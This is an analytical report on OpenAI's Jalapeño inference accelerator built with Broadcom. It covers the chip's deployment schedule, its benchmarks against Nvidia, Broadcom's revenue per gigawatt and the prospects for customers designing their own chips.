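Jalapeño is an inference accelerator that OpenAI designed with Broadcom. It is the first product of a collaboration that OpenAI (2025) announced on October 13, 2025. At the time, the companies planned to deploy 10 gigawatts of OpenAI's accelerators, installing the first racks in the second half of 2026 and the last by the end of 2029.

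By the time of the October announcement, OpenAI and Broadcom already had agreements to develop and supply the chips, and the first design was a month from tape-out. The announcement added a term sheet for racks containing the chips and Broadcom's networking equipment. A term sheet outlines a deal before the full contract and usually doesn't oblige anyone to buy.

In March 2026, Tan said he expected OpenAI to deploy the chip in volume in 2027, at over 1 gigawatt. In June, according to the MarketBeat transcript, he said OpenAI had contractually committed to 1.3 gigawatts in 2027, which is 13 percent of the 10-gigawatt total.

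### From samples to volume deployment

In September, Tan said Broadcom had shipped Jalapeño during the quarter to August 2. The chip was less far along than this suggests, because a new chip goes through several stages before it is deployed in data centers at scale.

| Stage | What happens | Date for Jalapeño |
|---|---|---|
| Tape-out | The finished design goes to TSMC | November 2025 |
| First silicon | OpenAI tests the first samples | First half of 2026 |
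| First shipments | Broadcom reports shipping the chip | Quarter to August 2, 2026 |
| First deployment | The chip starts serving OpenAI's users | Planned by the end of 2026 |
| Volume deployment | OpenAI installs 1.3 gigawatts | 2027 |

Accounts differ on when the first samples were working. According to ServeTheHome's account of OpenAI's slides at Hot Chips, an annual processor conference, OpenAI's coding assistant Codex was running on Jalapeño in early 2026. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Jalapeño* in late August that OpenAI had spent only three months testing actual silicon, which suggests that the samples arrived around May. By June 24, OpenAI had samples running in its laboratory at its target speed and power for production.

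The chips Broadcom shipped by August 2 were probably samples too. In the Stock Alarm transcript of the September call, Tan speaks of "production shipments" of Google's TPU 8i and Meta's MTIA, but says only that Broadcom "shipped" Jalapeño. On August 25, more than three weeks after the quarter ended, Shan and colleagues reported that OpenAI would not have anything beyond engineering samples for some time. At the time, TSMC was making a revised version, which should do about 25 percent more work per watt.

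OpenAI expected to have a limited number of systems in place in 2026 and more in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Its next goal was 100 megawatts, about a thirteenth of the 2027 commitment. It also planned to collect reliability data with data center operators through January. Shan and colleagues expected production to rise gradually during 2027, with most output near the end of the year.

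So nearly all of the 1.3 gigawatts was still to come when fiscal 2027 began in November 2026, and much of it may come late. Anything Broadcom ships in November or December 2027 will count toward fiscal 2028. But Broadcom has to ship the chips before OpenAI can install them, so the revenue should come somewhat earlier than the deployment.

The 1.3-gigawatt commitment amounts to roughly a million chips. A group of 128 chips, including the ordinary processors that manage them, draws about 160 kilowatts, so 1.3 gigawatts would run about 8,100 groups. The number would be lower if that power also has to run the cooling.

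OpenAI was still negotiating for some of the data center space in December. The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its 'Jalapeño' AI Chips* reported that OpenAI might install about 300 megawatts of the chips in a data center leased from SB Energy, which is majority-owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank. *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its Custom Jalapeno Chips* (Faisal, 2026) says the site is near Austin, Texas, and has a planned capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, but adds that Reuters could not immediately verify The Information's report. The lease would cover less than a quarter of the 2027 commitment.

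Microsoft may provide more of the space. The Decoder reported in June that Microsoft was expected to buy 40 percent of the chips. If that share applies to the 2027 deployment, it comes to about 520 megawatts. Together with the Texas site, that would leave almost 500 megawatts to go elsewhere. Microsoft would presumably use its chips to run OpenAI's models, since Roach (2026) reports in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI's internal use* that OpenAI does not yet plan to offer the chip more widely.

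### How the chip works

OpenAI designed Jalapeño mainly for interactive agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps. Each step can start only after the previous one finishes, so small delays in each answer add up to a long delay over the whole task.

Since prefill needs a lot of arithmetic and decode needs fast memory, some operators run the two phases on separate groups of chips. OpenAI uses the same chips for both. Shan and colleagues explain that the balance between long questions and long answers changes during the day, so one of two separate groups can sit idle while requests queue for the other. Keeping both phases together also avoids sending each conversation's cache of intermediate results across the network.

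The chip uses HBM4, a newer generation of high-bandwidth memory than the HBM3E in most accelerators shipping in August 2026. It can read 15,400 gigabytes a second from memory, just over twice as much as Google's Ironwood. At that rate, one chip can generate at most 110 tokens a second for a single user of Llama 3 70B, compared with 52 on one Ironwood chip.

Jalapeño's cores and memory are divided into matching slices, and each group of cores has a short path to its own slice. In a GPU, data passes through a more complicated memory system, which adds delay. The disadvantage of OpenAI's design is that it requires careful placement of weights and caches, and detailed code for each new family of models. OpenAI uses Codex for much of this work. With its help, engineers got three models outside the original production plan running well within two months, according to OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first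 results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026).

Jalapeño also seems less specialized than its purpose implies. Two of those three models, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5, came from other companies, and Shan and colleagues call Jalapeño a general chip for inference. That lowers the risk that a change in model design will make it obsolete.

TSMC makes the chip with a 3-nanometer process, as TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* also reports. One die does the arithmetic and is about as large as the factory's equipment can print in a single exposure. A smaller die beside it holds the SerDes.

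A rack holds 128 of the chips, and six of Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 switch chips connect each one to all the others. More switches and optical links can join 16 racks, or 2,048 chips, into one scale-up network. Shan and colleagues estimate that this network makes up only about 10 percent of the system's cost. It allows OpenAI to run much larger models, or handle much longer conversations, than it does in 2026.

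### How it compares with Nvidia's processors

OpenAI published its first measurements on August 25, 2026. It used InferenceX, a public benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, with questions of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. It compared the results with those of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell (GB200) and its successor, Grace Blackwell Ultra (GB300).

| Model | Nvidia system | Peak tokens per second per kilowatt, Jalapeño and Nvidia | Jalapeño's lead | Shortest time for a full answer, Jalapeño and Nvidia |
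|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 and 44,960 | 1.9 times | 1.03 and 1.80 seconds |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 and 11,781 | 1.7 times | 1.65 and 5.99 seconds |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 and 11,862 | 1.5 times | 1.56 and 5.31 seconds |

The token counts include both questions and answers. OpenAI calculated the kilowatts from each chip's official power rating, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Jalapeño never drew more than 550 watts for long in these tests, so it may be more efficient than the table implies, unless the Nvidia chips also ran well below their ratings.

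Tan went further in September, saying that Jalapeño outperforms the Grace Blackwell Ultra in throughput as well as in performance per watt. The throughput claim holds only when the chips use equal power. Multiplying OpenAI's figures by the power ratings shows that one GB300 processes about 20 percent more DeepSeek tokens and about 30 percent more Kimi tokens than one Jalapeño. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* also puts Nvidia's lead per package at 20 to 25 percent.

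OpenAI has good reason to care more about the result per kilowatt. Shan and colleagues say the company is limited by data center power, not by money or floor space. With a fixed supply of electricity, OpenAI can answer more questions by installing a larger number of small, efficient chips. Broadcom then has to get more chips made for each gigawatt.

OpenAI also reports some larger advantages, including 104 times as much throughput per kilowatt as the GB300 on DeepSeek when both systems generate 169 tokens a second for each user. That was the GB300's top speed, which a system reaches by serving very few people at once, leaving most of its capacity unused. Jalapeño can generate tokens that fast while serving many people. The ratio matters for a premium service that promises very quick answers, but it is a poor guide to the cost of ordinary use.

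Shan and colleagues came closest to an independent test. They watched the benchmark run in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed that the answers to a set of school mathematics problems were about as accurate as on Nvidia's chips. But OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and Shan and colleagues did not run the full set of tests. They also did not see results from AgentX, a harder benchmark with long, multi-turn conversations, which they consider closer to real use. That gap is important because OpenAI built the chip for agents.

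Shan and colleagues also think Blackwell is the wrong chip to compare Jalapeño with. Nvidia was already starting to ship its next generation, Vera Rubin, in August, and Rubin also uses HBM4. At a similarly early stage of its software, Rubin did 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the GB200 had. Even so, they found Jalapeño produced more output per megawatt than the best public Rubin results, which Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave had published in July.

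Jalapeño's result was achieved without speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together. The Rubin results used it. Shan and colleagues say it cuts the cost of each token by a factor of three to five, so adding it is an obvious way to improve Jalapeño's result.

Tan was more modest about Rubin, calling Jalapeño "comparable" to it on OpenAI's own workloads. He attributed this to OpenAI's announcement of the week before, but that announcement contains no comparison with Rubin. OpenAI wrote only that the lead widened further on its own most advanced models, and gave no figures.

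The evidence that Jalapeño outperforms Blackwell per watt is strong, and there is reasonable evidence that it can compete with early Rubin systems. How it will compare once OpenAI has installed it in large numbers is harder to predict, because by late 2027 Nvidia will have had more than a year to improve Rubin's software.

### What "half the cost of a GPU" means

Tan also said in September that Jalapeño does all this at "half the cost of a GPU". He did not name the GPU or say which cost he meant. It could be the price of a chip, the price of enough chips to fill a gigawatt, or the full cost of producing a token, including electricity and buildings.

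He probably meant the price per gigawatt. Later in the call, Rasgon pointed out that Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt seemed far below the figure a competitor had suggested for its own products. Tan replied that XPUs cost less than half as much and that Rasgon's observation supported his point. A customer that pays half as much for the hardware still needs the same building and electricity, so its total costs would fall by less than half.

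Shan and colleagues compared total costs and found that Jalapeño and Vera Rubin produced almost the same number of output tokens per dollar. This is hard to reconcile with Tan's claim if he meant Rubin, because a chip that does more work per megawatt and costs half as much to buy should produce noticeably more tokens per dollar. Tan may have meant an older GPU, or his claim may come true once OpenAI adds speculative decoding. Shan and colleagues attribute part of Jalapeño's cost advantage to Broadcom's profit margins, which are high but lower than Nvidia's.

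### The successors and the 10 gigawatts

Filling the 10 gigawatts will take later chips as well as Jalapeño. In August, OpenAI described a second generation as "deep in development" and said a third was taking shape. Tan said in September that the second was approaching tape-out and that Broadcom was already working with OpenAI on the third. He expected OpenAI to deploy more than 5 gigawatts of Jalapeño and its successor in 2028.

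| Year | Planned deployment | Running total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | A limited number of systems | Close to zero | OpenAI's plan |
| 2027 | 1.3 GW | 1.3 GW | Contractual commitment |
| 2028 | More than 5 GW | More than 6.3 GW | Tan's "line of sight" |
| 2029 | Up to 3.7 GW | 10 GW | What remains of the 2025 plan |

The steepest rise comes between 2027 and 2028, when deployment has to grow almost fourfold. If OpenAI achieves that, it can install less in 2029 than in 2028 and still reach 10 gigawatts by the end of 2029. If it only doubles its 2027 deployment in 2028, it will have to install more than 6 gigawatts in 2029 to reach the same total.

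The jump would be a little easier if installations sped up during 2027. If half of the 1.3 gigawatts arrived in the last three months of the year, OpenAI would enter 2028 installing about 220 megawatts a month. It would still need to nearly double that pace, to an average of about 420 megawatts a month in 2028, and each month's chips would need more electricity than the entire Texas building under discussion in December.

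Jalapeño reached tape-out in November 2025, and most of its output is due about two years later. If OpenAI's second chip reaches tape-out in late 2026 and takes just as long, most of its output will arrive near the end of 2028, and OpenAI will have to rely on Jalapeño for much of that year. The second chip could be quicker, because OpenAI will already have working software and experience of running the racks, but a serious fault in the first samples would delay it by months.

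OpenAI also buys processors from other suppliers, including Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras, according to *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026), an account of the company's computing strategy. Friar writes that having a credible choice between suppliers helps OpenAI control prices. OpenAI needs some of these suppliers anyway, since it can't train new models on Jalapeño.

OpenAI is short of power, so it would be unlikely to leave a finished data center empty while it waited for a late chip. It could install GPUs there instead, and Broadcom would then lose the sale for that building rather than just be paid later.

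## How do gigawatts of computing turn into revenue?

Broadcom's customers plan in gigawatts because electricity limits how many chips a data center can run. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in the company's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (August 2026; the title uses Nvidia's fiscal year) that land, power and a building often have to be secured two or three years ahead. Once a 1-gigawatt site is ready, its owner can choose different chips but can't easily get more power. Huang had made the same point in Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025): "you still only have 1 gigawatt of power."

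Customers who order in gigawatts can also reserve capacity before the chips for it are fully designed. OpenAI's 10-gigawatt plan covers several generations of chip, which may draw very different amounts of power, so a target number of chips would mean little. SiliconANGLE argued in an August analysis that the gigawatt had replaced the GPU as the unit of purchase. But Broadcom reports its sales in dollars, so analysts have to convert gigawatts into dollars.

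### The calculation

Broadcom's revenue from its XPU customers is the number of gigawatts of computing it ships multiplied by its content per gigawatt. "Content" is the analysts' word for the value of Broadcom's products in each gigawatt. If content is $20 billion per gigawatt, shipping 2 gigawatts brings in $40 billion. Total AI revenue is somewhat higher because Broadcom also sells networking chips to data centers that use other companies' processors, and the customers' gigawatts don't include those data centers.

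Content per gigawatt depends on each chip's price and power use. A gigawatt is a billion watts, so a price of $20 per watt gives $20 billion per gigawatt. Each Jalapeño chip needs about 1,250 watts, including its share of the processors that manage it, so a gigawatt can power about 800,000 chips. At $20 billion per gigawatt, each chip and its share of the networking would sell for about $25,000.

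Tan expects content per gigawatt to stay about the same from one generation to the next. Newer chips cost more to make, so Broadcom charges more for them, but each one also draws more power, so fewer fit in a gigawatt. The chips in this example, and their prices and power, are invented:

| Invented chip | Price, including networking | Power, including networking | Chips in 1 GW | Content per GW |
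|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older chip | $20,000 | 1,000 watts | 1,000,000 | $20 billion |
| Newer chip, price rises as fast as power | $36,000 | 1,800 watts | 556,000 | $20 billion |
| Newer chip, price rises faster than power | $54,000 | 1,800 watts | 556,000 | $30 billion |

Tan's argument holds only if price and power rise at the same rate. They may not, because a customer with a fixed supply of electricity should be willing to pay more per watt for a chip that does more work per watt.

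Tan gave two different answers about dollars per gigawatt on the June call, according to the MarketBeat transcript. He first told Ben Reitzes of Melius Research that the figure was "relatively stable". Later he told Joshua Buchalter of TD Cowen that Broadcom's content per gigawatt "will increase" with each generation, as XPUs gain more memory, more dies and built-in general-purpose processors. In September he again called it stable.

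### Nvidia's content per gigawatt

Nvidia says its content has risen a lot. Huang gave the November 2025 figures below, and he and Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, gave the August 2026 ones.

| Nvidia generation | Stated in November 2025 | Stated in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | $20 billion to $25 billion | About $18 billion |
| Grace Blackwell | About $30 billion | About $25 billion |
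| Vera Rubin | Higher than Blackwell | About $40 billion |

The estimates for Hopper and Blackwell fell between the two calls, although Nvidia had been selling both for some time. They are round numbers and, like Tan's, should be treated with caution.

Huang expected content to keep rising after Vera Rubin. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that he resigned in November 2026, so this was the view of Nvidia's previous management.

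Part of the increase comes from selling more kinds of equipment. The $40 billion covers GPUs as well as general-purpose processors, several types of networking and a separate inference chip from Groq. At a planned site in Portsmouth, Nvidia expects 4.25 gigawatts to support about 1.5 million GPUs, or roughly 2,800 watts per GPU. At $40 billion per gigawatt, Nvidia would take in about $113,000 for each GPU and the equipment around it.

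Huang put the cost of a complete data center at about $60 billion per gigawatt, so Nvidia would receive two-thirds of that. Broadcom's share should be smaller even if its chips cost as much as Nvidia's, because its customers buy some of the other equipment elsewhere. For example, Tan said in September that Broadcom doesn't necessarily supply the system memory in AI servers.

### Ten gigawatts and $100 billion

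On the March call, Rasgon tried to check the $100 billion forecast against the customers' plans. He counted 8 or 9 gigawatts for 2027 at about $20 billion per gigawatt, or $160 billion to $180 billion in total. Tan replied that 2027 was "getting close to 10" gigawatts. At Rasgon's price, that would bring in up to $200 billion, twice the forecast.

"In excess of $100 billion" would be an odd way to describe $200 billion, though it technically includes it. If the forecast means roughly $100 billion, then 10 gigawatts would bring in only $10 billion per gigawatt.

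The mismatch came up again in June. Buchalter recalled Broadcom talking about $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, and pointed out that 10 gigawatts would then imply much more than $100 billion. Tan answered that content would increase, which made the mismatch larger. Earlier on the same call, he had told Rasgon that Broadcom was "planning to ship 10 GW in 2027", so it is hard to treat the 10 gigawatts as merely what customers hoped to install.

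### Thirty gigawatts and $345 billion

By September, Rasgon could do the calculation for two years, using his totals of 10 gigawatts for 2027 and 20 for 2028. Broadcom's outlook was $115 billion for fiscal 2027 and $230 billion for fiscal 2028, which is $11.5 billion per gigawatt in both years. Rasgon asked whether this was the right level to expect.

Tan didn't give a figure in his reply. But near the end of the call, Vijay Rakesh of Mizuho asked how dollars per gigawatt would change with later XPUs, and Tan put Broadcom's content at "$20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt", according to Stock Alarm. That is about two to two and a half times what his outlook implies.

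The table shows how many gigawatts the forecast revenue would correspond to at different prices per gigawatt. The gigawatt figures are slightly too high because they attribute all AI revenue to the six XPU customers.

| Content per GW | Where the figure comes from | Fiscal 2027, $115 billion | Fiscal 2028, $230 billion | Share of the 30 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $11.5 billion | Outlook divided by Rasgon's count | 10 GW | 20 GW | 100% |
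| $15 billion | Low figure recalled by Buchalter | 7.7 GW | 15.3 GW | 51% + 26% = 77% |
| $20 billion | Rasgon in March, low end of Tan's range | 5.8 GW | 11.5 GW | 58% |
| $30 billion | High end of Tan's range | 3.8 GW | 7.7 GW | 38% |

At Tan's prices, $115 billion pays for roughly 4 to 6 gigawatts in fiscal 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI alone plan to deploy 6.3 gigawatts that year. That would cost at least $126 billion, which would exceed Broadcom's outlook even without any sales to Google or Meta.

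Morningstar's *Broadcom*, a research note for investors, estimates that 20 gigawatts for Anthropic and OpenAI implies $200 billion to $400 billion of sales over two years. That is $10 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, which includes both the figure implied by the outlook and the bottom of Tan's range. The top of Morningstar's estimate is more than Broadcom expects from all its AI customers.

### Possible explanations for the gap

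Tan's main explanation is that late data centers will leave "somewhat less" than 30 gigawatts in production. Delays are surely part of the answer, but the shortfall would have to be much larger than "somewhat less" suggests. At $20 billion per gigawatt, Broadcom would ship about 17 of the 30 gigawatts, and at $30 billion it would ship fewer than 12.

He also said that Broadcom tries to be conservative and that demand exceeds the $115 billion for which it has secured supply. The gigawatt figure may therefore reflect what customers want, while the dollar figure may reflect what Broadcom is confident it can deliver. This explanation fits the September call reasonably well, but it fits less well with Tan's comments in June, when he spoke of shipping 10 gigawatts and forecast only "in excess of" $100 billion.

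Timing could explain a little more. Tan reminded Rasgon that the revenue outlook covers fiscal years. If the customers' plans are for calendar years and deliveries keep rising, perhaps 2 to 4 of the 30 gigawatts would arrive in the two months after fiscal 2028 ends. That would raise the implied content per gigawatt to $12 billion to $13 billion, still far below $20 billion.

Even that small effect could disappear, because Broadcom ships chips before customers switch them on. With a two-month delay, chips shipped in fiscal 2028 would start running in calendar 2028, and the two totals would match. With a longer delay, the totals would differ again, because Broadcom would already be shipping chips for 2029. Tan did not discuss this delay in his answer to Rasgon, so its effect is an inference.

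Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt also varies between customers. Buchalter said in June that Tan had mentioned this before, which makes sense because each XPU has its own design and some customers buy more networking. But spending by all the customers still has to add up to the $115 billion total. If Anthropic paid $20 billion per gigawatt for its 5 gigawatts in 2027, only $15 billion would be left for the other five customers' 5 gigawatts, and Google alone should account for more than that.

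Tan also told Rasgon that XPUs cost less than half as much as GPUs. This helps explain why Broadcom's content is lower than Nvidia's, but not why the range Tan gave later on the same call, $20 billion to $30 billion, is so much higher than his outlook implies. The claim is also hard to reconcile with that range. Less than half of Vera Rubin's $40 billion would be under $20 billion, which is below the range. Less than half of Blackwell's $25 billion would be under $12.5 billion, which fits Rasgon's $11.5 billion, but Tan's range would make XPUs about as expensive as Blackwell. The comparison is rough because a customer's total cost includes equipment that Broadcom doesn't sell.

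People may also be measuring gigawatts differently, though Tan did not raise this possibility. A data center uses some of its power for cooling and other equipment. If a fifth of the power went to these, $20 billion per gigawatt of computing would be $16 billion per gigawatt of data center. The $345 billion would then pay for almost 22 of the 30 gigawatts, and "somewhat less" would be a fair description. This explanation works only at the low end of Tan's range, and there is no direct evidence that he was measuring power this way.

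### What Anthropic's first gigawatt cost

The best check on Tan's range is Anthropic's $21 billion of orders for its first gigawatt. They support the low end, but they are for complete racks, which include other companies' parts. If those parts made up a quarter of the price, Broadcom's own chips would account for about $16 billion.

The financing for the same gigawatt is larger. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom closed a first tranche of $35 billion in June for Anthropic's 1-gigawatt deployment. The extra $14 billion might cover other suppliers' equipment or financing costs, so treating all $35 billion as Broadcom's content would be a mistake. Broadcom's executives gave no breakdown on the September call.

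Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt therefore seems more likely to be $15 billion to $20 billion than $11.5 billion or $30 billion. If it stays stable at that level, the company's expected AI revenue of $58 billion for fiscal 2026 would represent about 3 to 4 gigawatts, and the $115 billion for fiscal 2027 about 6 to 8. If Broadcom shipped all 10 gigawatts for $115 billion, its revenue per gigawatt would have to fall sharply in a single year, and Tan has said nothing to suggest that.

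At $11.5 billion in revenue per gigawatt, Broadcom needs to ship almost 9 of the 10 gigawatts to pass $100 billion in fiscal 2027. At $15 billion to $20 billion, it needs to ship only 5 to 7, so it could still meet its forecast if several large data centers opened late.

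## Can AI companies make their own chips without Broadcom?

Broadcom's customers can afford to hire their own chip designers, and several have done so. A further step is customer-owned tooling (COT), in which the customer completes the design, deals directly with the foundry, and owns the masks, the patterned plates used to print circuits onto silicon. A customer that switched to COT would no longer need most of what it buys from Broadcom.

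### Tan's argument

On the March call, Tan said that to make its own chips, an AI company would need leading chip designers, fast SerDes, advanced packaging and the networking to join chips into clusters. He said the chips would have to be more than adequate, because the company has to compete with Nvidia's chips and with rivals that train their models on something better. He added that few companies can make 100,000 chips quickly at acceptable yields. He expected no competition from customer-owned tooling (COT) "for many years to come", but accepted that it would arrive eventually.

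Tan sells the service that COT would replace, so he has an interest in customers and investors believing this. An analyst on the call also mentioned a twofold performance lead for Broadcom while asking a question, but that figure is neither Tan's own nor a measurement.

He argues that AI companies cannot do this work alone, that they need Broadcom in particular rather than one of the other firms that sell design services, and that Broadcom will keep its share of the work. The last claim matters most for the revenue forecast.

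### What yield does to cost

Yield is the percentage of chips that work. A foundry charges for the whole wafer, the disc of silicon that holds many dies, so the good dies have to cover the cost of the bad ones. Suppose a wafer costs $20,000 and has room for 60 large dies (both figures are invented):

| | 80% yield | 50% yield |
|---|---|---|
| Good dies per wafer | 48 | 30 |
| Cost per good die | $417 | $667 |
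| Wafers needed for 100,000 good dies | About 2,080 | About 3,330 |

The lower yield adds $250 per die, or $25 million for 100,000 dies, which a large AI company could easily afford. The additional 1,250 wafers are a bigger problem when foundry capacity is scarce. With only 2,080 wafers, the company would get about 62,000 good dies and have to wait for the rest.

Failures during packaging cost much more, because a faulty package usually also wastes the memory inside it. If each $417 die goes into a package with $8,000 of memory and other parts, a working package costs about $8,860 when 95 percent of packages work and $11,220 when 75 percent do. For 100,000 working chips, the difference is about $236 million.

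Yields tend to fall as dies get larger. If defects fall at random and 80 percent of dies of a certain size have none, only 64 percent of dies twice that size will have none. Designers compensate by adding spare cores, so a die with one bad core can still be sold. Broadcom's extensive experience with earlier chips helps it get good yields.

Still, 100,000 chips is a low threshold for this market. At Jalapeño's power consumption, they would draw only about 125 megawatts, and OpenAI plans to install roughly a million Jalapeños in 2027.

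### Between full service and COT

Companies can take over some of Broadcom's work without taking over all of it:

| Arrangement | What the customer does | What the design firm does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full service | Architecture and core design | Physical design, SerDes, memory purchases, production | Jalapeño |
| Shared design | Main compute die, memory purchases | Input/output die, much of the production | Google's TPU 8t |
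| COT | Whole design, contract with the foundry | Licenses individual circuit blocks, if anything | Tesla's car chips |

Even under customer-owned tooling (COT), the customer depends on a foundry and memory makers, so "in-house" is a loose term. Companies often use it for any chip their own engineers helped design.

### Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft

Since 2019, Tesla has designed the chips that run its cars' driving software, and Samsung has manufactured them. In July 2025, Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract with Samsung for a later generation. But a car needs only a couple of these chips, and they use ordinary memory instead of HBM, so Tesla avoids the packaging and networking that Tan described.

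Tesla did need them for Dojo, its system for training AI models, because many chips had to work together. It disbanded the Dojo team in August 2025, though its chief executive, Elon Musk, said in January 2026 that work would resume on a new version. Tesla may have disbanded the team because its priorities changed, but its experience fits Tan's view that a cluster is much harder to build than a chip.

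Amazon is a better test because it runs data centers on the same scale as Broadcom's customers. Annapurna Labs, an Israeli chip designer that Amazon bought in 2015, designs its Trainium accelerators. Outside firms Marvell, of the United States, and Alchip, of Taiwan, have helped with later-stage work. By December 2025, Amazon said it had deployed more than a million Trainium chips, ten times the number Tan used as his benchmark.

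Trainium3, which Amazon released that month, is slower than Ironwood, Google's best chip of the same year. It reads about 4,900 gigabytes a second from memory, two-thirds of Ironwood's rate. Anthropic still uses Trainium heavily. An adequate chip can succeed if it is cheap enough, which Tan leaves out of his argument.

An in-house chip can be worse than Broadcom's and still be worth using if it is cheap enough. Suppose a 1-gigawatt data center costs $40 billion, including $20 billion for Broadcom's chips, and an in-house design would cut the chip bill to $12 billion. The total falls by a fifth, to $32 billion. Ignoring electricity costs, the in-house chip would be the better buy if it did more than 80 percent as much work per watt. This is true only if the company can get more power. Otherwise, it would give up as much as a fifth of its output, and Tan's insistence on the best chip makes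 more sense.

Microsoft has had a slower start. It announced its first AI accelerator, Maia 100, in November 2023 and its second, Maia 200, in January 2026. The Information reported in June 2025 that production of the second chip had slipped by at least six months, into 2026. The trade press has linked the design firms Global Unichip and Marvell to the Maia line.

Microsoft's Maia 200 looks competitive. Its memory is nearly as fast as Ironwood's, and Microsoft said the chip gave 30 percent more performance per dollar than the newest other hardware in its data centers. But Microsoft began with a single data center region in Iowa, which is weak evidence that it can produce the chip in volume. Microsoft was also expected to buy a large share of OpenAI's Jalapeño chips, which Broadcom supplies, despite having its own accelerator.

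Amazon has deployed accelerators in very large numbers without Broadcom designing them, but it needed a specialist team, years of practice and some outside help. Its record therefore doesn't show that a company new to chips could do the same alone.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI already does the architecture of its chips, and it is hiring for the next stage, physical design, which is a large part of what Broadcom does for its customers. OpenAI's job listing *Physical Design Engineer* describes a role on its in-house physical design team, within a hardware group that is developing the chips after Jalapeño.

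OpenAI may want engineers who can work more closely with Broadcom, or it may intend to replace some of Broadcom's work in a later generation of chips. The companies show no sign of ending their partnership yet, since Broadcom is also working on the two chips after Jalapeño.

Anthropic is further behind. *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two companies were in talks in July 2026, but that the project was at an early stage and Anthropic had not committed to a design. In August, Anthropic confirmed that it was building a chip team, but it gave no timeline and did not say whether it would manufacture the chips itself, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to build in house chip design team for Claude hire engineers*.

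Anthropic's job listing covers nearly everything that Broadcom does for a customer, including physical design, packaging and relations with the foundry, and says each recruit will be "one of a small number of people covering a large surface". *Anthropic is using Claude to design its own AI chips* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) summarizes a report by The Information that the team had 15 people by November and was using Claude to speed up its engineering work. The report does not say that the team has finished a chip, so 24/7 Wall St. is premature in commenting that 15 people are reportedly all it takes when an AI model does the design work.

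Anthropic could afford to design its own chip. Reuters' industry sources put the cost of designing an advanced AI chip at roughly half a billion dollars. That is about 2 percent of the $21 billion Anthropic agreed to pay for its first gigawatt of TPU racks, so a small saving on each chip would cover the design cost.

Time is a bigger obstacle. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI took about 16 months to go from its first hires to the tape-out of Jalapeño, and most of that chip's output is due about two years after tape-out. If Anthropic started hiring in August 2026 and kept the same pace, it would reach tape-out around the end of 2027 and high volume near the end of 2029. Claude could shorten the design work considerably, but it would do less to shorten the months a foundry needs to make the first samples or the time needed to build up packaging and memory supply.

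A chip that Anthropic designs itself is very unlikely to reduce Broadcom's revenue in fiscal 2027 and unlikely to reduce it much in fiscal 2028. Even after that, it may not replace Broadcom. Anthropic told Reuters it would keep using hardware from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and it could hire a design firm for its own chip, as OpenAI did.

Meta develops its MTIA chips with Broadcom, so it is not an example of a large AI company leaving Broadcom. It could, however, add another partner, as Google has.

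### Google's arrangement with MediaTek

Google designs the compute die for the TPU 8t, and MediaTek, best known for smartphone chips, designs the input/output die, according to Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026). An ASIC, or application-specific integrated circuit, is a custom chip. Google also buys its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the TPU 8t. For Broadcom's TPUs, Broadcom buys the memory and adds 15 to 20 percent to the price, by Counterpoint's estimate.

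Counterpoint considers this markup Google's main reason for the change. If the memory for one chip cost $5,000, the markup would be $750 to $1,000, or up to $1 billion for every million chips. That gives Google a good reason to change suppliers even if it is satisfied with Broadcom's engineering. Tan's list of technical requirements does not address the markup.

MediaTek's forecasts have risen quickly. Reuters' *Taiwan's MediaTek targets billions in AI accelerator chip revenue by 2027* (2025) reported the original forecasts, and TrendForce's *MediaTek Reportedly Secures Google v7e, v8e TPU Orders* (2025) then reported that Google's orders were far larger than expected. TSMC was planning to expand advanced packaging for these projects more than sevenfold by 2027. TrendForce also covered MediaTek's April forecast, and Taipei Times (2026) covered its forecast from the end of July. The October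 figures come from EconoTimes' *MediaTek Expects US$2.5 Billion From First AI Accelerator Program in Q4 2026* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Accelerator revenue in 2026 | Accelerator revenue in 2027 | Target share of the custom accelerator market |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1 billion | "Multiple billions" | At least 10–15% within two years |
| April 2026 | $2 billion | Several billion dollars | 10–15% |
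| July 2026 | No new figure | $12 billion to $16 billion, from the target share | 15–20% |
| October 2026 | $2.5 billion in the fourth quarter | About $16 billion | About 20% |

These are forecasts, but the one for late 2026 is close enough to delivery to be fairly reliable. The first chips shipped in September. In April, when MediaTek expected $2 billion for the year, Counterpoint expected shipments of about 400,000 chips, or about $5,000 each. That price is low, but it makes sense if Google pays for the memory separately. At the same price, $16 billion in 2027 would mean more than 3 million chips.

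If MediaTek delivers anything like these numbers, the claim that AI companies need Broadcom in particular will be hard to defend. MediaTek would have delivered several times the 100,000 chips in Tan's test with its first AI accelerator. Google would have shown that a customer can design its own compute die and hire another company for the rest.

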